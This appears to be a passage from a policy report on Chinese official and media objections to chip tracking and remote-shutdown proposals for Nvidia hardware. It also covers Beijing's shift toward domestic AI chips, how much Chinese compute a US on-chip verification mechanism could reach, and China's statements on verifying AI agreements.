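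The charge about remote shutdown also had a basis in US proposals. Foster had suggested blocking chips at start-up, and the bill as introduced that May ordered a study of ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. A Chinese official who read the bill could reasonably have concluded that some members of Congress wanted to be able to disable chips. There was much less reason to think that the H20 could already be shut down remotely, since Nvidia had been selling the chip for well over a year before the bill was introduced.

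### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August it published a longer argument, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and it issued a Chinese version the next day.

Nvidia aimed the longer piece at Washington at least as much as at Beijing. It noted that some "pundits and policymakers" wanted hardware that could disable chips without the user's knowledge or consent, and that others suspected such hardware might already exist. It argued that any such built-in control is a single point of failure, and that hackers and hostile states would try to take it over. In Nvidia's view, no secret backdoor is good, because security depends on finding and removing weaknesses, as the industry did after researchers discovered the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

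Its main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with stored keys. Security researchers found flaws that could have let attackers tamper with it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Chinese writers soon used the same example against Nvidia, as proof that Washington had asked for such access before.

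Nvidia was less categorical about location. It accepted software that helps customers monitor and repair their machines "with the user's knowledge and consent", and said that features such as "find my phone" differ from backdoors because the user controls them. A location check that the owner chooses to run would be consistent with this position. Nvidia's November 2026 requirement that cloud companies outside the United States use its monitoring tool is harder to reconcile with it, because customers still know about the software but can no longer refuse it without losing their good standing with Nvidia.

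It is unclear whether the CAC ever reached a conclusion about the H20. It announced the result of its Micron review within two months. Twelve days after the Nvidia summons, Global Times reporters were still relying on outside experts to explain how a backdoor might work, and Chinese diplomats who took questions about Nvidia in November 2026 did not mention a finding. The CAC may not have needed one, since Chinese authorities had already sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20 by 12 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

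### State and party media in August 2025

The first state media reports mostly repeated what the regulator said. Xinhua, the state news agency, and CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, both gave the US call for "tracking and positioning" as background in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) and *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025). These reports show that the government wanted foreigners to know about the link to the US bill, but they contain no objections beyond the regulator's.

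A commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" appeared the next day. Media around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*, the commentary demanded "convincing security proof" and compared protecting cybersecurity with protecting national territory. The tone was harsh, but the demand left Nvidia a way to regain trust by supplying the proof.

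The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, pointed out that the commentary never appeared in the newspaper. An editor, Meng Fanzhe, wrote it for the paper's WeChat commentary account, recorded a video version, and signed off as "Your Party newspaper commentary guy". Meng did not use the title "People's Daily commentator", which the paper keeps for pieces that express the leadership's consensus. David Bandurski, the project's director, concluded that officials had approved an attack meant to spread online and make Nvidia uncomfortable. If he is right, the commentary is good evidence that the party wanted pressure on Nvidia that week, but poor evidence that the leadership had settled on a policy about on-chip features.

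*US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), published in the government's English-language newspaper *China Daily*, treated tracking as a minor part of a larger complaint. It described the H20 as "customized", if not castrated, for the Chinese market. Its main argument, which did not depend on its claims about backdoors, was that Washington had released the chip to slow Huawei. Statements by US officials supported this argument. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that China would not get Nvidia's best, second-best or third-best products and that the aim was to keep the Chinese reliant on American technology. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said that the policy would deprive Huawei of market share.

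The most detailed case against on-chip features came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* describes the account as affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The unnamed author described several ways to build a shutdown function. A circuit in the H20's power management could cut the supply when the chip reached a preset temperature, voltage or running time, such as 500 hours. Altered start-up code could check the chip's location or authorisation and stop it from running if the check failed. A driver update for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could carry an instruction that activates a hidden function or sends data out. The author gave no evidence that anyone at Nvidia had done any of these things.

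The post then lists four functions that on-chip governance could perform:

1. Locking a chip unless its maker keeps renewing a licence.
2. Locating the chip by timing its replies to landmark servers.
3. Recording the chip's state, training tasks and computing load, so that users can prove compliance with US rules.
4. Restricting what the chip may run and how many chips may work together.

The second is an accurate description of a delay-based check. The third matters most for treaties because it is close to what researchers have proposed for verifying a cap on training runs. So by August 2025, an outlet linked to the state had presented the core of hardware verification to the Chinese public as a kind of backdoor. However, the complaint was about compliance with American rules, and the post did not discuss checks that both countries might agree on.

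One step in the post's argument is weak. The CNAS report suggests loosening export rules for companies that build in governance features, including for sales to low-risk Chinese customers. The author treated Washington's recent decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China as grounds for suspicion, but US officials had openly given commercial reasons for it. The author also complained that the H20 had only about a fifth of the H100's computing power and missed a Chinese energy-efficiency standard (0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, against a required 0.5). Neither complaint concerns surveillance, and the post closed by advising consumers that they could choose not to buy the chip. It reads like an argument for Chinese chips, with security as one of several reasons.

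Global Times, a combative newspaper in the *People's Daily* group, took a more technical approach two days later. In *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*, 马 and 武 (2025) interviewed Chinese security specialists, who said that US agencies had many ways to put backdoors into chips, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, pointed to drivers, which are complex, change often and could collect location data from nearby wifi networks. Zhou also described an American intelligence agency inserting code into a US hard-drive maker's products. If officials believe that backdoors can be added without the manufacturer's knowledge, even a sincere promise from Nvidia cannot reassure them.

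Another specialist in the article, Liu Xinran of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, argued that outsiders cannot effectively check Nvidia's denial in a short time because most of the H20's design is secret and its key drivers and firmware are closed. This is probably the best argument in the campaign, and it holds whether or not there is a backdoor. Staff at Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, offered a less convincing example, a hidden setting in Intel processors, possibly requested by the NSA, that switches off a built-in management component. If the NSA did request it, it may have distrusted the component too. Both 360 and Qi An Xin also have a commercial interest in fear of foreign hardware.

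### Commercial media and individual commentators

Chinese commercial outlets mostly reported the dispute without taking the regulator's side. Yicai, a business news service, gave Nvidia's denial prominent space, and *Southern Metropolis Daily* asked the company for comment on the evening of the summons. This coverage shows that editors felt free to print Nvidia's side, but it is weak evidence of government policy.

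Individual writers made bolder claims, which are the weakest evidence of what officials think. Asia Times quoted the technology columnist Wang Xinxi, who speculated that because Nvidia's chips have encrypted areas users cannot read, the company might have added location tracking before any law required it. Chen Kai, a writer in Fujian, called the H20 a "freak" and imagined similar probes scaring investors away from other American chip makers. ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips* reports a common charge among Chinese analysts that Washington had punished Huawei on security grounds while exporting hardware that could be used for surveillance. That comparison probably resonates in Beijing, since many American officials treated the possibility of a Huawei backdoor as reason enough to act.

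### Official statements in 2026

By July 2026 the official language had become more general. After reports that the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills would join the annual US defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned the plan. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes Liu objecting to "negative content about China" in the bill, the disruption of supply chains and the "blocking and hobbling" of Chinese companies. Liu did not mention location data, backdoors or remote shutdown, although one of the three bills was about tracking. The omission may mean little because the embassy was responding to all three bills at once, but Liu had an easy opportunity to repeat the CAC's complaint.

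The foreign ministry took several questions about Nvidia in November 2026:

- On 3 November a reporter asked about claims that Nvidia was making some data-centre partners provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The spokesperson Mao Ning did not know the details but called for fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cooperation, according to 每日经济新闻's *外交部回应“英伟达要求其合作伙伴必须将至少51％的服务提供给非中国企业”有关报道* (2026).
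- On 9 November the subject was 600,000 Nvidia chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. 孟 (2026), in *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*, quotes the spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that China's position on US chip shipments was consistent and that reporters should ask the responsible authorities.
- On 11 November US lawmakers' calls for tighter limits drew another reference to China's position, as reported in 北京日报's *美官员呼吁收紧对中国获取先进AI芯片的限制，外交部回应* (2026).
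- On 12 November, after US allegations of Chinese espionage connected with Nvidia, Mao told Washington to stop inventing spy stories as an excuse for a technology blockade. The remark appears in 新京报's *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026).
- On 17 November Guo answered a question about a US investigation into a Singapore company with the same phrase about a consistent position, according to 王 and 朱 (2026), in *外交部回应美国政府调查涉英伟达芯片一事*.

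These answers come from authorised government spokespeople, so they are more official than anything on WeChat, but they contain very little information. None of the questions was about tracking features, so the answers are not evidence that Beijing had dropped its objection. The ministry also had a reason to be restrained. A reporter mentioned on 9 November that the Chinese and American presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week.

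Nvidia's announcement on 30 November was a better test, because it concerned a real and compulsory location tool. The technology news site 快科技 covered it the next day in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) and told readers not to mistake the tool for a built-in GPS device or a remote shutdown system. That is calmer and more accurate than most of what Chinese media published in August 2025. No official Chinese response could be found as of 5 December, but only five days had passed, and the requirement does not specifically target chips that Nvidia sells into China. It could still affect Chinese companies that rent computing power in Southeast Asia, so Beijing may yet object.

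### What the objections were about

The table sorts the complaints by subject. The last column shows whether each objection would logically apply to a check that both governments had agreed on. It does not cover how Chinese officials would feel about such a check.

| Objection | Who made it | Would it apply to an agreed check? |
|---|---|---|
| Location data: foreigners could find out where chips are | The CAC; Yuyuan Tantian; 马 and 武 | Partly. Each side would learn where the other's declared chips are, but China would have consented and would get the same information |
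| Remote shutdown: foreigners could disable chips | The CAC; officials' reported fears in Chen; Yuyuan Tantian; 马 and 武 | Only if the agreed hardware could disable chips, which checking compliance does not require |
| Data security: chips could leak files or reveal what they are computing | The CAC, through the laws it cited; the Ministry of State Security; Yuyuan Tantian | Yes, especially for checks on how chips are used |
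| Closed designs: nobody outside Nvidia can confirm what the chip does | Liu Xinran, in 马 and 武 | Yes, unless both sides can inspect the design |
| Containment: Washington wants to hold China back | China Daily; the embassy; the foreign ministry | Not to the check itself, though China could say the same of the limits being checked |

The most alarming charge was that the chips could be shut down remotely. It would also be the easiest to address in an agreement, because a verifier doesn't need to be able to switch off a chip to detect a violation. Negotiators could leave out the shutdown function, but China would still want proof that nobody had hidden one in the hardware.

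China's objection about data security is harder to address, because a check on training runs has to reveal something about the work a chip is doing. It would therefore apply even if each side had equal rights to inspect the other.

Liu's point about closed designs is also a practical demand, which American negotiators would presumably make too if China offered to monitor Huawei's accelerators with secret firmware and asked Washington to trust the results.

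## Why Chinese buyers were moved to domestic chips

Between July and November 2025, Chinese regulators increasingly restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips, starting with those that Chinese products could most easily replace. If fear of backdoors had been the main reason, the restrictions should have covered American chips fairly evenly until someone showed that they were safe. That fear may still have mattered, especially for government computers, but the purchasing record is easier to explain as an effort to help Huawei and other Chinese chip makers and to depend less on Washington.

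### The restrictions of 2025

In mid-July 2025, as Washington was letting H20 sales resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the television network CNBC that the US should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported the next month that senior Chinese officials had found Lutnick's comments insulting, and that the CAC and two economic agencies had then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The measures came in this order:

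- **31 July:** The CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20.
- **12 August:** Bloomberg reported that companies had received notices discouraging use of the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national-security work.
- **17 September:** The Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had designed for China.
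- **10 October:** The same newspaper reported that customs officers at major ports were checking shipments to make sure companies had stopped ordering these chips. The officers later widened the checks to catch smuggled advanced chips.
- **5 November:** Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

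These are the dates of the press reports, which relied mostly on anonymous sources. Beijing gave most of its instructions privately, so officials may have acted some weeks earlier.

According to the September report, before the CAC gave its instruction, regulators had asked Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers how their processors compared with the Nvidia products that US rules still allowed into China. The regulators concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. They would have had little reason to make this comparison if they had been worried only about hidden functions.

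### The H200s in Hong Kong

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales gave Beijing a harder choice, because the H200 is far more capable than the H20. According to the Washington think tank IFP, it has the same logic die as the H100, with more and better memory. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent of several hundred thousand H200s.

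Most of those chips don't seem to have arrived. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, so US licensing was not the obvious obstacle.

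In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000. Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model. The stockpile in Hong Kong was thus at least three times the quota officials had discussed.

Chinese buyers clearly still wanted Nvidia's H200s. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. By 5 December, no approval for the stockpile had become public, and Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence.

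Chinese companies were meanwhile trying to buy a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500 workstation card, which complies with US export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, while Nvidia reportedly expected to make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. One source said partners might get 5–10% of their orders, which would give the three companies only 150,000 to 300,000 cards. It is unclear whether Beijing will allow the cards into China.

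### New limits on rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, where Chinese customs and the usual US limits on shipments to China don't apply. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials were studying the practice by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

Nvidia acted before the government did. In early November the Financial Times reported that the company was requiring cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The requirement covered only new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff communicated it verbally, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, pointed out that compliant cards were also scarce,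 so both of China's legal sources of Nvidia computing power were running short.

Some Chinese companies hurried to reserve computing capacity abroad, according to a Reuters story based on three unnamed people and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Companies were contacting data-centre operators, and one major Chinese cloud provider was debating whether to lock in capacity. The companies feared that Congress would pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill aimed at such rentals.

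The executive branch acted first. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

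The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule applies once Chinese customers have access to about 760 H100s. Data centres that work as a linked system count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large customer between two buildings. Centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

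The BIS rule is much stricter than Nvidia's. A cloud company that rented 4,900 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese customers would satisfy Nvidia's 51% requirement but exceed the BIS limit more than six times over.

Suppliers and lenders responded quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

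### Four explanations for Beijing's policy

People explain China's purchasing restrictions in four main ways. The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When restrictions should tighten | Which chips they should affect | What should make Beijing relent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of backdoors | After news of tracking or shutdown plans | All American chips, above all in sensitive work | Technical proof that the chips are safe |
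| Industrial policy | When American products threaten sales of Chinese ones | Those with a good Chinese substitute | A shortage that Chinese makers cannot fill |
| Insecurity of supply | After sudden changes in US rules | Any chip on which China might come to depend | A believable promise of steady supply |
| Bargaining with Washington | Before and during trade talks | Whichever chips Washington or Nvidia most wants to sell | A concession in return |

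#### Fear of backdoors

Fear of backdoors fits the events of summer 2025 quite well. The notices about the H20 came less than two weeks after the summons, and their strongest warnings concerned government and security work. And the CAC, a security regulator, reportedly gave the September instruction about the RTX Pro 6000D.

Beijing's partial opening to the H200 is much harder to explain this way. The January 2026 US rule requires H200s bound for China to go through independent testing in the United States, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). An official who thinks American agencies tamper with hardware should therefore be more suspicious of the H200 than of the H20. But Beijing approved some H200 purchases that same month without announcing that anyone had found the chips safe.

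The timing of events in 2026 also doesn't fit the idea that tracking proposals were driving purchases. If the proposals were the cause, Chinese officials should have become stricter after a House committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March. Instead, in July they were telling companies that they could buy H200s for training. Chinese companies also kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, where foreign operators control the machines and could more easily watch or cut off their work.

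This explanation doesn't account for why regulators compared the performance of Chinese and American products before stopping orders, even if Beijing will tolerate some risk in private companies but very little in state systems. That difference in tolerance would explain the ban in state-funded data centres. It might even explain reserving inference for Chinese chips, because inference handles customers' data and keeps live services running.

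#### Industrial policy

Beijing has wanted for years to replace foreign chips. Kyle Chan described China as "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency" in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026. From April to July 2025, the US restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip protected Huawei from its main competitor. When Washington lifted the restriction, Chinese officials replaced it with their own.

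The choice of chips also supports this explanation. Officials pushed companies away from the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, which they thought Chinese products could match, but made a limited exception for the H200, which Chinese products could not match. The exception covered only training, which kept the large inference market open to Chinese designers. Stan also says the ban in state-funded data centres was meant to support domestic suppliers.

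It is less clear what industrial planners gain from leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Chinese chip production. If Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes, keeping the H200 out adds little to its sales today. But it may reassure investors that new factories will have customers. It also keeps programmers from relying even more on Nvidia's software, which Lutnick had said he wanted them to do.

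#### Insecurity of supply

The US government reversed its policy on both the H20 and the H200 during 2025, and in November 2026 it restricted access to rented chips. A Chinese company that planned its data centres around American rules would have had to change its plans several times in less than two years. Lutnick's remark made this worse, because buyers who learn that a seller hopes to get them addicted will expect the seller to exploit that addiction later.

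Chinese companies tried to buy or reserve as many imported chips as possible, as customers usually do when they expect a shortage, but Beijing held them back. AsiaOne attributes Beijing's decision to concern about depending on US technology, and a government can reasonably prefer a smaller supply that nobody can cut off.

But that preference doesn't fully explain the stockpile either. The H200s are in Hong Kong, where US regulators can't easily take them back. A government worried only about a future cut-off would bring them in now and keep buying Huawei's chips as well. Beijing must have thought the H200s would slow the move to domestic chips, which makes its worries about supply hard to separate from industrial policy.

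#### Bargaining with Washington

Refusing to buy chips can put pressure on Nvidia, which has friends in the White House, wants Chinese revenue and lobbies for permission to earn it. By showing little interest in the H20, Beijing could also argue that access to weak chips was not a favour that called for concessions in return.

The timing of some chip decisions is consistent with a link to US-China trade negotiations. The October 2025 customs checks became public the day after China announced broad controls on rare-earth exports, and about three weeks before Trump met President Xi in South Korea. The H200 permission followed trade talks, and the January 2026 approvals came while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting China.

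Other dates don't fit a bargaining motive. Reuters reported the state data-centre ban six days after the South Korea meeting, when a negotiator would have had less reason to tighten restrictions, although officials may have issued the order earlier. Beijing may have been saving the Hong Kong stockpile as a concession for the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, but no deal to release it had become public by 5 December. The US rental rule took effect the same week as the summit and may have prevented a deal.

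Future purchases could still partly settle how much bargaining and industrial policy each explain the move to domestic chips. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. If Washington eases the rental rule and Beijing then releases the H200s, bargaining will look more important than it does now. If Beijing blocks the RTX Pro 5500 as it blocked the 6000D, industrial policy will look like an even stronger explanation.

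Current evidence suggests that industrial policy was the main reason Chinese buyers were moved to domestic chips, and that worry about dependence on foreign chips explains much of the rest. Bargaining probably affected the timing of some measures. Fear of backdoors may have determined policy for government systems, and it gave officials a public justification for measures they also wanted for other reasons.

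This weakens the third step of the claim, that Chinese officials see tracking as surveillance and therefore turn buyers away from US chips. Even if no one in Congress had proposed chip tracking, Beijing would very likely still have discouraged purchases of the H20 and kept foreign chips out of state-funded data centres. The tracking proposals may have made the first notices earlier or harsher, but they probably had little other effect.

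### How much Chinese computing power a US mechanism could reach

Whatever caused the shift, it limits verification, because a feature that Nvidia or AMD builds into its own chips reveals nothing about Huawei's Ascends.

The newest estimates, from IFP and reported by ServerNews, are that Chinese organisations can now use computing power equal to that of 4.6 million H100s and will be able to use the equivalent of 8.8 million in 2027. These totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. US-designed chips would supply about 65% of the 2027 total.

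The 65% figure covers everything that Chinese companies have accumulated, smuggled or rented. It is therefore compatible with Jensen Huang's remark, quoted by Reuters, that US restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's data-centre chip market to effectively nothing, because Huang was talking about current sales in China. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, also find that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia.

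A US-made mechanism can cover at most *U*/(*U* + *D*) of the total computing power, where *U* is the computing power of the US-designed chips and *D* is that of the Chinese ones. For 2027, *U* is 65% of 8.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 5.7 million. *D* is about 3.1 million, assuming that nearly all the other chips are Chinese.

IFP expects rented chips to provide 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from 1 million this year. If all the rented chips are American designs, only about 2.9 million of the 5.7 million American H100-equivalents would be in China itself, out of a total of 6 million there. The table shows how both shares would change if Chinese output grew beyond the 2027 forecast and the American supply stayed the same.

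| Chinese-made computing power | Most that a US mechanism could reach, including rented chips | Most it could reach inside China |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million (2027 forecast) | 65% | 49% |
| 6.2 million (twice the forecast) | 48% | 32% |
| 9.2 million (three times) | 38% | 24% |
| 12.3 million (four times) | 32% | 19% |

Chinese-made computing power would have to rise about 86% above the 2027 forecast, with no growth in the American supply, before a US mechanism covered less than half of the wider total, which could take several years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still finds that Huawei's output would fall from about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power to 2%. But that comparison is with Nvidia's worldwide output, so Huawei could fall further behind and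 still supply a growing share of the chips in China if Washington and Beijing both keep Nvidia's products out.

A draft government plan would bring some Chinese data centres to a low share of US chips much sooner. It would spend $295 billion on a national grid of AI data centres using 80% Chinese chips, perhaps by 2028, according to James (2026) in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. If the 80% refers to computing power, a mechanism in US chips could cover at most a fifth of that grid. James doubts that Chinese factories can make enough chips in time.

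All these figures are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that estimates of China's computing power vary widely, and therefore recommends that Washington require cloud companies to identify their customers. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong alone equal about 13% of IFP's present total. If the forecast leaves out those H200s and Beijing lets them in, the 65% rises to about 67%.

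#### Why the practical share is lower

The 65% figure holds only if every American chip can run the mechanism, including those already in use. A software check might come close to that if Nvidia supported older models, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't yet offer attestation on the H100, H200 or H20. A feature that needed new hardware would cover much less of the total. If American designs also make up 65% of today's 4.6 million, or about 3 million, their number would grow by about 2.7 million by 2027. A feature built into only those new chips would cover 31% of the 2027 total.

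Smuggled chips are another difficulty. If the owners kept all of them hidden, the 65% would fall to about 57% on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, and to 47% on its high estimate of 1.6 million. Smuggling in 2026 would lower it further, and Nanos and colleagues see signs of a great deal of it in trade data. A treaty could help because Beijing could offer the owners an amnesty and order them to register the chips, whereas a US tracking mandate gives them a strong reason to keep the chips hidden.

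The new rental rule, which came out after IFP made its forecast, could also reduce coverage. If the rule held rented capacity at this year's 1 million H100-equivalents, American chips would supply about 56% of a smaller 2027 total. If it ended such rentals, the share would be the 49% in the last column. Rented chips are also the easiest to check, because they are in places like Malaysia, where inspectors may not need Beijing's consent. Closing this route would slow Chinese AI development, but it would also leave the United States unable to monitor some of the development that remained.

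#### What the uncovered chips could do

Even 65% coverage would not be enough to verify a limit on training. The 3.1 million H100-equivalents outside the mechanism would equal two-thirds of all the computing power China has today. A forbidden training run that required 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 3% of them. The amount of computing power a mechanism misses therefore matters more than the share it covers, and that amount grows as Huawei delivers more Ascend chips.

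The division of work that Beijing encouraged in July 2026 helps verification a little. If Chinese companies do most of their training on Nvidia chips and use Ascends for inference, a US-made mechanism would cover more than 65% of current training. But an agreement would give cheaters a reason to move their training to Ascends. Huawei is also pursuing the training market. Its Ascend 960DT, designed for training, should be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews.

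Verification that relied only on features in American chips would also be lopsided, exposing more of America's computing power than of China's. American developers use almost entirely American-designed chips, so these features could in principle cover nearly all the computing power in the United States but only part of China's. To correct this, American negotiators would need inspectors or a comparable feature in Chinese chips.

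## What China has said about verification by agreement

Features built into American chips would miss much of China's computing power, so an effective check on Chinese AI development would need Beijing to agree to admit inspectors or to put a comparable feature into Huawei's chips. In its main statements on AI in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government neither offered such agreement nor ruled it out. It has accepted intrusive inspections in other fields, mostly under treaties that bind all members equally. Some Chinese scientists had endorsed research on verifying AI agreements, including with hardware, before Congress took up chip tracking. The tracking proposals may have made Chinese agreement less likely, but they did not reverse any known Chinese policy.

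### Official texts on AI

On 26 July 2025, five days before the CAC summoned Nvidia, a government-backed conference in Shanghai published a 13-point Chinese proposal for governing AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It contains no provision for inspections, for declaring how many chips a country owns, or for confirming that anyone is keeping a promise. Some of its proposals come close to the subject:

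- **Traceability:** Countries would explore "traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse. This would presumably help a regulator find out who had misused a service, which is a domestic task.
- **Mutual recognition:** Leading AI countries would build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. They would need common test methods, but each would still be relying on the other's testers.
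- **A common standard for computing power:** A treaty that caps training runs would need an agreed unit of computation. The plan, however, groups this standard with electricity, networks and data centres, as part of building infrastructure.

The plan does not mention verification, but this is weak evidence that Beijing opposed it, because the plan sets no limits on what anyone may build and so would have given inspectors little to check. The summons cannot explain the omission because it came after the plan, although the Chip Security Act was already two months old when the plan was released. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 was similarly vague. It called for AI that people could review, monitor and trace, but did not specify whether those people could include foreigners.

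Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference, according to CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025). Such a body could in principle run inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, if its members gave it the power. But Chinese officials have mostly promoted international cooperation on AI as a way of sharing technology. China's main resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, in July 2024, was about helping poorer countries build AI capabilities. Two years later, the country's economic planning agency and other departments issued a further plan for AI cooperation. Its eight areas include data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

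The omission is more telling in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025), because the paper endorses verification for several other technologies. It calls for "verifiable" cuts by the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. It also supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and a protocol with "an effective verification mechanism" for the Biological Weapons Convention. For military AI, it calls for human control, compliance with the laws of war, national quality controls and a broad international framework, but not for any means of checking that other countries are complying.

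This could mean the government had become warier of verifying AI in the four months after the summons. But the white paper also promotes a Chinese-Russian draft treaty against weapons in outer space, and both versions of that draft, from 2008 and 2014, left verification to a possible later protocol. Beijing seems inclined to negotiate principles for a new technology first and leave verification until later. If so, the white paper might have omitted verification for AI even without the dispute over chip tracking.

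### What the talks of 2026 produced

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI more in 2026 than before the summons. They had held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, at which Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on AI technology. The Chip Security Act was introduced a year later, so chip tracking was not the original source of the complaint.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed regulating AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. In late July, officials still planned to hold the first round in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for a summit on AI because it feared China was getting ahead. If the Chinese government believed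 this, it might expect to get better terms by waiting.

The first round of AI talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI talks one sentence, after its account of the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, which probably made the talks easier but gave Chinese negotiators little occasion to raise chip tracking.

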